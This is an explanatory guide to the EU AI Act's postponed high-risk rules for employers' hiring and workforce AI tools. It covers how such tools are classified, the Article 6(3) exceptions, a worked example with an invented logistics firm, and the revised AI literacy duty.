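# The EU AI Act delay agreed in May 2026 and employers' use of AI in hiring and HR

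## What the AI Act asks of employers and what the May 2026 deal changed

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. The Act classifies many AI tools that employers use to recruit, select, direct or assess people as "high-risk" and allows them only under strict requirements. Those requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 7 May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, agreed to postpone them, and the postponement became law in July. The requirements for recruitment, performance-management and workforce tools now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.

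The delay affects only one part of the Act. The Act's bans on certain practices, duty to support staff in understanding AI, and rules on telling people when they are dealing with a machine already apply, as do older laws on data protection, discrimination and labour.

### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act defines an AI system as software that runs with some autonomy and works out from its input what to produce, such as a prediction, text, recommendation or decision. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this covers both software that learns from data and software that reasons from rules and facts written by human experts. An older scoring tool may therefore fall under the Act even if it was never trained on data.

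The Commission, the EU's executive, describes four levels of risk. The top level covers practices that the Act bans, such as detecting employees' emotions at work (except for medical or safety reasons) and certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems, the next level, are lawful, but their makers must meet a list of requirements before selling them and their users must follow rules of their own. The third level carries transparency duties. A chatbot's maker must make sure people know they are not talking to a human, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. Everything else counts as minimal risk. When it prepared the original proposal, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall into this group. That estimate is a poor guide to HR software because it covers AI of every kind and predates the spread of generative AI, and the Act lists most of the obvious HR uses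 as high-risk.

One duty applies even to AI systems at the lowest risk level. Every organisation that provides or deploys an AI system must support its staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways, and the rules for each now have their own start date. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product must undergo an outside safety assessment. Annex I lists the relevant product laws, which cover toys and lifts among other things. Article 6(2) covers AI whose purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas. Employment is the fourth area, which lawyers usually cite as "Annex III, point 4". A program that ranks CVs is neither a product covered by those laws nor a safety component of one, so it can be high-risk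 only through Annex III.

### Providers and deployers

A company's obligations depend on its role. Under *Article 3*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its authority. If a software firm sells a CV-ranking tool to a supermarket chain for its recruiters, the software firm is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer. Most employers will be deployers for most of their HR tools.

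The Act places heavier obligations on providers of high-risk systems than on deployers, the organisations that use them. Before a high-risk system reaches the market, its provider must have a risk management system, control the quality of the data, build in logging and human oversight, register the system in an EU database and write instructions for deployers. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a post on the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's blog, describes these as product safety obligations, which may be new to makers of HR software. The same post treats deployers' duties as a more natural extension of data protection and employment law: competent human oversight of the tool, information for the people it affects, and information or consultation for workers.

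An employer can be both provider and deployer, as when a bank builds its own promotion-scoring model and uses it on its own staff. Data Protection Report also treats any organisation that puts its own name on a chatbot as a provider under the transparency rules, even if someone else supplies the underlying model. On that reading, an employer that runs a recruitment chatbot under its own brand has a provider's duty to tell candidates that they are talking to a machine.

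### Why hiring and worker management count as high-risk

The lawmakers explain in *Recital 57* of the preamble, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that these systems can appreciably affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights as workers. The recital lists recruitment, promotion, dismissal, the allocation of tasks by personal traits, and monitoring. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance adds that AI may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination at every stage from recruitment to retention, and that monitoring tools may undermine privacy. Rejected applicants seldom learn how they were ranked, and one widely sold tool can repeat the same error across many employers.

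### From the Commission's proposal to the Official Journal

SpringLex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* preserves the original timetable, which set 2 August 2026 as the general start date and gave AI in regulated products one more year. The timetable was based on the assumption that a network of national authorities to supervise the rules and a set of harmonised standards would be ready in time. Harmonised standards are technical specifications from the European standards bodies, and a provider who follows them is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements.

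Neither arrived on time. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the high-risk standards by April 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). They missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025.

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), that the start of the high-risk rules should depend on the availability of standards or other support tools. "Omnibus" is Brussels shorthand for a law that amends several others at once. Niestadt (2026) describes the mechanism in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament. The Commission would first confirm that the tools were available. The rules would then start six months later for Annex III systems, which include HR tools, and twelve months later for AI in regulated products. If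 the Commission made no decision, the rules would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

This left employers without a fixed start date, which made procurement hard to plan. If the Commission had declared the standards ready on 1 December 2026, for example, the duties for hiring tools would have begun on 1 June 2027. Until the proposal became law, the old date of August 2026 still applied. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a law firm's guide published that December, advised companies to continue their high-risk compliance work because it was unclear whether the proposal would pass.

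Parliament and the Council both rejected the conditional start, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and preferred to make the Commission's backstop dates the fixed start dates. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026. Parliament followed later that month by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, and its version set fixed dates for predictability and legal certainty, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reported. Negotiators failed to reach a deal in April, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) noted, but agreed one on 7 May that kept the fixed dates. The European Commission's press release that day, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), listed employment among the areas where the rules would apply from 2 December 2027.

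The May deal had to become law before the original high-risk rules started to apply in August. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Support had fallen since March, mostly because more members abstained. The Council gave its approval on 29 June, and the presidents of the two institutions signed the act on 8 July. It was published in the Official Journal, the EU's law gazette, on 24 July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or the Digital Omnibus on AI. New EU laws commonly enter into force twenty days after publication, but on grounds of urgency this one did so after three, on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk rules would have started.

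The legislature said it delayed the rules because standards, guidance and the creation of national authorities were late, which could have made the rules costly to follow and hard to apply on the original date. Whether this justified a sixteen-month delay is disputed.

Because the date is fixed, the duties for HR tools cannot start early, even if every standard is ready by the spring of 2027, or late, unless the legislature amends the Act again. The preamble to the amending regulation urges the Commission to have the support measures in place in due time, but the start date does not depend on whether it does so. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service.

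### What Article 113 now postpones

The AI Act's dates are all in Article 113. The Act "entered into force", meaning it became part of EU law, in August 2024. Its provisions "apply" from the day people must obey them, which Article 113 sets chapter by chapter.

The amended text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* gives in full, postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. For employers these hold the following:

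- Section 1 contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk.
- Section 2 contains the requirements for the system itself, such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.
- Section 3 contains the duties of the companies involved. Article 26, the main list of deployers' duties, is here, and so is Article 27, which requires certain deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights.

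The postponement has one small exception, Article 6(5), which obliges the Commission to publish guidelines on classification. It places no duty on employers.

The rest of the Act keeps its original schedule. Chapter I, which includes the literacy duty, and Chapter II, which contains the bans, have applied since 2 February 2025. The chapter on penalties has applied since 2 August 2025, except for the fines for providers of general-purpose AI models. The transparency duties in Article 50 (Chapter IV) started on 2 August 2026 as planned, but providers of content-generating systems already on the market were given until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output.

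Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a significant decision about them based on a high-risk system's output, which could include rejecting a job application. It sits outside Chapter III, so Article 113 leaves its original start date of 2 August 2026 in place, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the same date. But the right depends on the system being classed as high-risk, and the rules for that classification do not apply until December 2027. The better reading is that an applicant cannot yet rely on Article 86 against an employer. A court could disagree, and data protection law may give the applicant another route to an explanation in the meantime.

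The amending regulation barely changes the content of the postponed duties. It leaves the employment entry in Annex III as it was, and according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the underlying obligations, from risk management to technical documentation, remain unchanged. Two other amendments affect employers. Companies still have an AI literacy duty, but a weaker one, although the Commission had wanted to remove it and make itself and the member states responsible instead. A new Article 4a also allows providers and deployers, exceptionally and under strict safeguards, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. This may help an employer check whether a screening tool disadvantages a minority, but the article does not require deployers to run such a check.

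### The dates that matter to employers

The AI Act's high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone tools on the Annex III list, which includes recruitment and workforce software. For AI in regulated products, such as lifts, they will apply from 2 August 2028. An employer that has such products on its premises does not get the later date for its hiring tools. The table shows where each duty stood on 5 December 2026.

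| Duty | Whom it binds | Old date | New date | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, including most emotion recognition at work (Article 5) | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | Applies |
| Measures to support AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged; softer wording since 27 July 2026 | Applies |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50(1)) | Providers, including employers with own-brand chatbots | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Applies |
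| Disclosing deepfakes and any lawful emotion recognition or biometric categorisation (Article 50(3) and (4)) | Deployers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Applies |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content (Article 50(2)) | Providers | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems marketed before 2 August 2026; otherwise unchanged | Applies |
| Bans on AI that generates sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material | Providers and deployers | None | 2 December 2026 | Applies |
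| Requirements for high-risk HR tools (Chapter III, Section 2) | Providers | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Postponed |
| Human oversight, information for workers and other duties of use (Article 26) | Deployers | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Postponed |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Certain deployers only | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Postponed |
| Explanation of individual decisions (Article 86) | Deployers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Applies on paper; little practical effect before 2 December 2027 |
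| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (Annex I) | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Postponed |

The exemption for existing systems also uses 2 December 2027 as its cut-off, so many HR tools on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

Authorities can in principle enforce the duties marked "applies" in the table. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for the bans, the transparency rules and the literacy duty. In practice, enforcement depends largely on the country, because employers are supervised mainly by national market surveillance authorities, which check compliance with the Act. In July 2026, Data Protection Report expected most member states to miss the August deadline for setting up these authorities, with appointments continuing for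 months or years. The amending regulation also gives the Commission's AI Office sole charge of certain systems, chiefly those whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. An employer that buys such a system from an outside supplier still answers to its national authority for how it uses the system.

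## How to tell whether an HR tool is high-risk

An HR tool is high-risk if it is an AI system, its provider intends it for a purpose in Annex III, point 4, and no exception applies. Five questions settle the matter, and they work best in this order:

1. Is the tool an AI system?
2. For what purpose does its provider offer it?
3. Does that purpose fall under point 4(a), on recruitment and selection, or point 4(b), on managing people at work?
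4. If so, does one of the four exceptions in Article 6(3) apply?
5. Does the tool profile people? If it does, the exceptions are unavailable.

The provider has to answer these questions, and market surveillance authorities can check the answers. An employer that buys the tool should be able to follow the reasoning, because its duties from December 2027 depend on the answers.

The fullest guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May with more than thirty examples from employment. The guidelines were due on 2 February, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The Commission extended the comment period by a month, to 23 July, and promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*,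 a software vendor's guide. No final version appears to have come out by 5 December 2026, so the examples below come from the draft and could still change.

Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But national authorities will probably use them as a starting point, so Secure Privacy advises any company that reaches a different conclusion to keep a written record of its reasons.

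### Is it AI, and what does the provider offer it for?

The first question rules out little modern HR software. A tool that predicts which applicants will stay for two years is AI under the Act, but a spreadsheet that adds up interview marks using a formula an HR manager typed in probably isn't, because it infers nothing.

The second question is about the tool's "intended purpose", the Act's term for the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales and promotional materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider must classify the tool before putting it on the market, so the classification does not depend on how a particular customer later uses it. However, an employer that gives a tool a new purpose, for example by using a general chatbot to screen CVs, may become its provider.

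A disclaimer alone does not determine a tool's purpose. If a supplier's terms of service exclude hiring but its website shows recruiters ranking candidates with the product, the European Commission would still treat the product as a hiring tool. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would assume that the system's purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable.

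Lawyers could contest that last step. The Act defines purpose by what the provider intends, and it defines foreseeable misuse separately. The maker of a general office assistant could argue that saying nothing about hiring doesn't mean it intended to offer a hiring tool. An employer can avoid much of this argument by asking the supplier for a written list of intended and excluded uses and comparing it with the sales material.

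### Recruitment and selection: point 4(a)

Point 4(a) covers AI intended for recruiting or selecting people. It lists targeting job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates, but the European Commission treats these only as examples. In the Commission's view, recruitment begins when an employer or agency first looks for possible applicants, even before it opens a formal procedure. Recruitment ends once the person has been hired and the employer would have to use a dismissal procedure to remove them. Checks on people hired provisionally therefore still count as recruitment.

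The Commission's high-risk examples include tools that:

- match CVs to a vacancy and rank the applicants
- search professional networks and CV databases for candidates and produce a shortlist
- score applicants' written or spoken answers in an online assessment
- combine employment records, financial data and online activity into a risk score for each applicant.

These tools all assess people. Software that converts file formats, or sorts degrees into standard categories without weighing them, only describes an application. If it produces a suitability score, or a competence profile that affects who reaches the shortlist, it evaluates the applicant. The Commission considers an appreciable influence on the decision enough, even if the software does not determine who gets the job.

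Whether a job advertising system is high-risk depends on how it chooses its audience. A system that picks social media users by age, education and browsing habits is high-risk because it affects who learns of the vacancy. A system that places a nursing vacancy on a nursing website because of the site's content falls outside point 4(a), since any visitor can see the advertisement. Point 4(a) also does not cover general campaigns that present the company as a good employer, if they do not relate to a vacancy. Nor does it cover tools that job seekers control, such as one that adapts a CV to a vacancy and shows the result only to the candidate.

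In the Commission's view, an AI system is exempt if it only turns a recruiter's list of tasks and required skills into a job description. If the system works out the required qualifications from a brief outline of the job, the Commission would classify it as high-risk, because requirements influence who succeeds and a system that draws on past hiring may repeat old biases. Read literally, this could cover an AI writing assistant that a provider markets for drafting job advertisements. The provider could argue that the manager who edits the draft sets the requirements, but that argument depends on human review, to which the Commission gives little weight.

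### Managing people at work: point 4(b)

Point 4(b) applies after hiring. It covers AI intended for decisions about the terms of work, promotion or termination, for allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or for monitoring and evaluating performance and behaviour.

The terms of work include pay, working time, leave and rest. Only fairly important decisions about them count. The European Commission's examples are refusing a leave request and significantly changing regular working hours. Allocating office space does not count, nor does scheduling lunch within a shift, as long as the worker's total break stays the same. Training is covered by point 4(b) when the results affect promotion, pay or the worker's chance of keeping the job, but a quiz in a voluntary course that gives feedback only to the employee is not.

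Promotion and termination decisions include failures to act. On the Commission's reading, an employer that lets a fixed-term contract lapse because an AI system advised against renewal has used AI for a termination. A system that only reminds the manager of the contract's end date, without evaluating the worker or suggesting a decision, may be exempt.

Whether a task-allocation tool is high-risk depends mainly on the data it uses. Punctuality, response times, acceptance rates and performance ratings count as individual behaviour or personal traits. Availability that workers enter themselves, a forklift permit and the distance to a delivery address do not, because they are objective facts tied to the job. The Commission adds that these objective criteria must not serve as a proxy for nationality or ethnicity.

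The Act refers to systems intended "to monitor and evaluate" people. The Commission reads the two verbs as alternatives, so it would treat a system that systematically tracks workers' behaviour as high-risk even if the system never scores anyone. A provider could argue that a system must be intended to do both.

The Commission does not treat systems as high-risk if they serve only a legal obligation, such as logging transactions under financial market rules. The same applies to systems that serve only medical or safety purposes or protect company property. A safety camera loses this exemption if its provider also offers it for measuring how fast people work.

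### Freelancers and platform workers

The heading of point 4 refers to "access to self-employment" as well as employment. The European Commission reads this as covering freelancers, independent professionals and platform workers wherever AI affects their access to work, whatever they are called in their contracts.

One of the Commission's examples is a tutoring platform that calculates a score for each self-employed teacher from student ratings, completed lessons and punctuality. If the score stays below four out of five for three weeks, the system suspends the account for a month, and continued low ratings lead to permanent deactivation. The Commission treats this as termination, because the teacher can no longer work through the platform. It also considers a ride-hailing system high-risk if it adjusts drivers' pay according to their ratings and completion times.

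Ordinary companies can be affected too. A legal department that uses AI to rank outside lawyers by response time and past ratings is allocating work on the basis of behaviour. HR may not know about such a tool if the legal or procurement department bought it, so an employer could miss the tool by listing only its HR software.

AI that compares tenders falls outside point 4(a) if it assesses the proposals and does not in effect select or exclude the self-employed people who submitted them. This distinction will be hard to make when a freelancer's proposal consists mainly of a CV. A courier app that suggests busy areas also falls outside if couriers can ignore the suggestions without penalty and the platform keeps no record of who followed them.

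### Why a human final decision is not enough

According to the European Commission, a tool can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision, though many employers assume otherwise. Classification depends on the tool's purpose, which a manager's sign-off doesn't change. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would make little sense for that oversight to exempt them.

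The Commission also reads "decisions" in point 4(b) to include cases where a person formally decides but relies significantly on the system. The law firm McCann FitzGerald warns employers in its *Employment Spotlight* not to assume that a "human in the loop" will change a tool's classification. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, an article for the law firm DLA Piper, likewise notes that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision that a person makes.

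How people use a tool can still serve as evidence. If staff complete an assessment themselves and the tool only tidies the text afterwards, this helps the provider show that an exception applies.

### The four exceptions and the profiling rule

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk under Annex III. The provider must show that the system meets at least one of four conditions. The examples are the European Commission's:

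- **A narrow procedural task.** The system checks an applicant's bar membership number against an official register and reports whether it is confirmed.
- **Improving the result of completed human work.** The system polishes the language of a finished promotion report without changing the manager's rating or recommendation.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions.** The system audits earlier hiring decisions for bias, using anonymised data, and does not affect current candidates.
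- **A preparatory task.** The system compiles attendance records that employees entered themselves into a monthly report, without scoring or flagging anyone.

The Commission wants authorities to read these conditions narrowly, since they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The Act has no general exemption for harmless tools, so arguing that a tool is harmless is not enough. The Commission also reads the conditions in light of a broader principle in Article 6(3), that an exempt system should not materially influence the decision. If a system performs a narrow task with large effects, a provider would stress that it meets one of the conditions, while an authority would stress its influence on the outcome.

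A CV parser, which extracts names, dates and qualifications from documents, may be exempt on its own. But if it feeds a ranking tool and the combination materially influences who gets an interview, the Commission would classify the two together as one high-risk system. It applies the same principle to AI agents that pass work to each other. A function can still qualify for an exception if it is separable and its output does not influence the decision.

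None of the exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, since it may involve no prediction or judgement.

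Under this rule, most of the HR tools that suppliers would most like to exempt do not qualify for an exception. A system that scores an applicant's suitability or predicts an employee's performance evaluates that person almost by definition. The exceptions are therefore mainly useful for software that moves, formats or checks information.

The rule on profiling protects recruiters as well as applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for hiring decisions that depart from past patterns, which could qualify for an exception. But it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made those decisions. That is profiling, so the system remains high-risk. A tool that profiles people is high-risk only if it also serves one of the purposes listed in Annex III.

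### What a provider must do to claim an exception

A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its assessment before it puts the system on the market or into service. According to the European Commission, the document should describe the system's purpose and explain why the system falls under Annex III, which exception applies and why, and why the system does not profile people. Authorities can ask to see the document. The provider must also register the system in the EU's public database.

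The amending regulation kept both duties but shortened the registration form. The European Union wanted to make registration simpler and more proportionate, so providers no longer have to enter a short summary of the grounds for the exemption or a list of the member states where the system is available. They must still name the exception they rely on.

The Commission encourages employers to check the database before they buy. Because of the shorter form, the database will show which exception the supplier claims but not the supplier's reasons. The Act lets authorities demand the full assessment but gives customers no such right, so an employer that wants it should ask for it before signing the contract.

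Authorities can re-examine a classification, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those rules. A provider that concludes its tool falls outside Annex III altogether does not have to document or register anything under Article 6(4). Providers therefore have a reason to prefer that conclusion, so employers have reason to ask how they reached it.

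### Five tools at one employer

Suppose Kestrel Logistics, an invented company, runs warehouses in Belgium and Poland. It has bought five AI tools from outside suppliers and uses each for the purpose its supplier describes. Under the Commission's draft, the tools would be classified as follows.

| Tool | Stated purpose | Annex III, point 4 | Exception | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV ranker | Scores applicants against a vacancy and lists the best first | 4(a) | None, because it profiles applicants | High-risk |
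| Interview scheduler | Matches calendars and sends reminders | 4(a) | Narrow procedural task | Not high-risk, but the provider must document and register it |
| Shift planner | Assigns shifts using each worker's punctuality and speed | 4(b) | None, because it profiles workers | High-risk |
| HR policy chatbot | Answers questions about leave and expenses | Outside | None needed | Not high-risk |
| Performance-scoring tool | Gives managers a monthly rating of each worker | 4(b) | None, because it profiles workers | High-risk |

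**The CV ranker** is the easiest to classify. The European Commission considers a nearly identical tool high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision, even though users can review and override them.

A supplier might try to present the product as a search tool instead. The Commission's draft exempts a system that organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search, but treats one that produces a shortlist from a recruiter's criteria as high-risk. Many search tools fall between the two because they list the most relevant results first. The draft adds to the uncertainty by calling the database a narrow procedural task but citing the paragraph on preparatory tasks. It is safer to assume that a tool ranks candidates if it orders results by how well each person fits the job.

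**The interview scheduler** also closely matches one of the Commission's examples, which is exempt even though it records candidates' accessibility needs. Lawyers could disagree about why the scheduler is not high-risk. The Commission says elsewhere in the draft that point 4(a) covers only tools that relate to or affect the substance of recruitment. A supplier could argue that arranging appointments does neither, so the scheduler needs no exception and no registration. Kestrel would have no high-risk duties either way. That could change if the scheduler used the CV ranker's scores to offer the best candidates the earliest appointments, because the two tools might then count as one system.

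**The shift planner** resembles the Commission's example of a retail or logistics scheduling tool that ranks workers by punctuality, missed shifts, refusals and ratings. In that example, lower-ranked workers get less important shifts, and possibly fewer of them, which affects their pay.

Kestrel could ask for a version that uses only availability, permits and location. The rule on task allocation would then no longer cover the planner, but point 4(b) still might. If the planner significantly changes people's regular hours, the workers' lawyer could argue that it makes decisions about the terms of work, whatever data it uses. Some data are also hard to classify. A forklift permit is an objective requirement and a driver's error rate is individual behaviour, but the number of hours someone has driven could be either.

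**The HR policy chatbot** is closest to the Commission's example of an assistant that answers new employees' questions. That assistant falls outside point 4(a) and would fall under 4(b) only if it affected the terms of work, monitored workers or fed into their evaluations. A chatbot that explains the leave policy does none of these. It would help to decide the terms of work if its supplier also offered it for approving or refusing leave requests, and it would monitor behaviour if the supplier offered reports on which employees ask about sick leave or trade unions.

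The chatbot is harder to classify when it gives a wrong answer, but an occasional error probably does not make it high-risk. Classification follows the intended purpose, and the supplier intends the chatbot to give information. A lawyer could still argue that a wrong answer affected an employee's terms of work, because an employee who reads that she has no right to leave may never apply for it, and the Commission's definition of a decision includes omissions by the employer.

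**The performance-scoring tool** clearly falls under point 4(b), and performance at work is one of the examples in the GDPR's definition of profiling. Kestrel could avoid the high-risk classification only by choosing a different kind of tool. The Commission would not classify a system as high-risk if it showed performance data only to the worker concerned and did not press people to work faster. The classification of a dashboard that shows managers team averages is less certain, because in a team of three a manager may be able to work out who is slow.

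The exclusion for feedback that only the worker sees could be challenged. Point 4(b) does not mention who receives the results, and the Commission says elsewhere in the draft that monitoring alone is enough to make a tool high-risk. A court could therefore find that such a tool is high-risk because it monitors performance. If Kestrel relies on the exclusion, it should make sure managers cannot see the scores and keep proof that they cannot.

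## AI literacy: what employers must do for their staff now

Employers must already take measures to support the AI literacy of people who use AI on their behalf. This duty applies whatever a tool's risk level, so an employer does not need to classify its tools first. At Kestrel Logistics, an invented company, it covers people who use the interview scheduler and the policy chatbot as well as those who use the CV ranker. The duty has applied since 2 February 2025, with softer wording since 27 July 2026.

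### What the July amendment changed

Article 4 originally required organisations to act to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy" (Springlex, *Article 4 AI literacy*). They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". The European Union added that they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

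Lawyers distinguish a duty of result, which requires achieving an outcome, from a duty of effort, which requires competent work towards one, as when a doctor treats a patient without promising a cure. The old AI literacy duty was already partly one of effort, because it included the words "to their best extent". Even under that text, the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers, told employers that they did not have to measure what their staff knew. MuchSkills' *The EU just started enforcing AI Act Article 4*, a software vendor's post, therefore overstates the change when it describes the amendment as a move from result to effort.

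The amendment mainly changes what an authority has to prove. Suppose a recruiter completes a good course and still believes that a score of 80 means an 80% chance of succeeding in the job. Under the old wording, an authority could have argued that she knew too little and that her employer should have done more. Now the authority has to show that the employer's measures were inadequate.

The new wording may be slightly stricter for an employer whose recruiters all understand AI well. Under the old wording, the employer could have argued that they already had a sufficient level of AI literacy. It must now take measures anyway, although checking what they know and briefing them on new tools may be enough.

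### How the negotiators arrived at this wording

A European Union negotiating document (2026), dated the day after the May deal, sets the institutions' versions side by side.

| Version | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act | Providers and deployers | Ensure a sufficient level of literacy, as best they can |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | The Commission and member states | Encourage providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level |
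| Council position, March 2026 | The Commission and member states | The same, with recommendations from the AI Board |
| Parliament position, March 2026 | Providers and deployers | Support the improvement of literacy, with no guaranteed level |
| Law since 27 July 2026 | Providers and deployers | Support the development of literacy, with no guaranteed level |

The Commission and the Council kept the higher standard but would have made it voluntary for employers. Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that Parliament instead kept the duty binding and lowered the standard. The final text largely follows Parliament but adopts the Council's provision for recommendations from the AI Board, a body of member state representatives. Parliament had also wanted the Commission to issue guidance on how to comply, but the negotiators settled for practical examples.

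The German employers' confederation (BDA) wanted to go further than the Commission. In *AI at work* (2026), it argued that the EU should delete Article 4 altogether and promote skills without legislation, because a voluntary rule would not be binding and would have little practical influence.

Samuel Goodger, a policy analyst, argued for a binding duty in the European Policy Centre's *AI literacy is not a luxury* (2026). He pointed to a Dutch government model that had wrongly flagged more than 30,000 childcare benefit cases. Amsterdam later built a welfare tool meant to avoid caseworkers' biases, but withdrew it after audits of a pilot found new problems. Goodger concluded that even well-intentioned projects can go wrong if people lack the knowledge to scrutinise them. The Amsterdam case, though, better supports having specialists who can test a tool than training everyone who uses one.

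### Union criticism and the burden on small firms

Unions and their allies mostly attacked the Commission's voluntary version. *Stop the Rollback*, published by the European teachers' union federation ETUCE, lists the removal of the literacy duty among its objections. ETUCE's European director, Jelmer Evers, called simplification a "smokescreen for dismantling hard-won regulatory safeguards". *The Digital Omnibus*, a Social Europe article on the package's effects on workers, also lists the literacy change among the proposals that it says weakened the Act.

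Their criticism eased once Parliament had restored a binding duty. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, acknowledged in a statement that Parliament's text upheld the literacy requirement, but still called for a separate law on AI at work with enforceable training rights. The European Trade Union Confederation's response to the May deal focused on machinery and product safety and did not mention literacy (reproduced in Estonian Trade Union Confederation, *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections*, 2026).

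The final text is still open to the objection that the duty is weaker. The law no longer contains the "sufficient level" standard, so workers' representatives cannot argue that a manager who misreads performance scores falls short of it.

In recital 8 of the amending regulation, the European Union defends the change by arguing that strict obligations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy would not suit every organisation and add to compliance costs, particularly for smaller firms. It also calls AI literacy a strategic priority that should not depend on legal duties and possible sanctions. The recital refers to data on the burden but gives no figures.

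The burden on small firms is a plausible reason to lighten their duty, but it does not explain why large companies needed the same relief. Large companies are also more likely to use AI. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, cites Eurostat figures showing that 55% of large enterprises used AI in 2025, compared with 20% of all enterprises with ten or more employees.

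### Whom the duty covers

Article 4 applies to employers of every size and sector. According to the European Commission, a company whose staff use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text must inform those staff of specific risks, such as hallucination (plausible but false output). By the same reasoning, the duty covers a manager who drafts appraisal letters with a general-purpose assistant.

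The duty extends beyond employees to other people who operate or use AI on the employer's behalf, such as contractors and service providers. In HR, that could include agency recruiters who work in the employer's applicant system. The Commission expects contractors to have the skills their task requires, so an employer can ask what training the agency's recruiters have had and brief them on its own tool.

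The duty probably doesn't cover applicants and workers whom a tool only assesses. The Act's definition of AI literacy mentions affected persons, but the Commission reads Article 4 as covering people who deal directly with a system and expects everyone else to benefit indirectly. On that reading, a warehouse worker doesn't gain a right to training just because software sets her shifts.

When it chooses its measures, an employer must take into account:

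- people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training
- the context in which they will use the AI system
- the people on whom they will use it.

The amendment left these factors unchanged. Because of them, a recruiter who uses AI to rank applicants needs more training than a colleague who uses it to translate the staff newsletter. If many applicants have foreign degrees or career breaks, the recruiter's training should also cover how the ranking tool treats them.

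### What the official guidance asks for

The European Commission wrote its questions and answers for the old Article 4. At a minimum, it expected organisations to give people a general understanding of AI and the tools in use, consider whether the organisation is a provider or a deployer, consider the risks of each tool, and base their measures on that analysis. It added that simply asking staff to read a tool's instructions might be ineffective and insufficient.

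The Commission updated the document on 27 July 2026. *EU AI Act Article 4* (Clemens, 2026), a guide for freelancers by the founder of a freelance platform, quotes the updated version, which prescribes no single format, requires no certificate and allows organisations to keep an internal record of their training.

Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which supervises the Act there, has adapted its advice to the new wording. Its *AI literacy* keeps the core content and adds that organisations should keep up with new developments. It does not require employers to appoint an AI officer or use a standard course.

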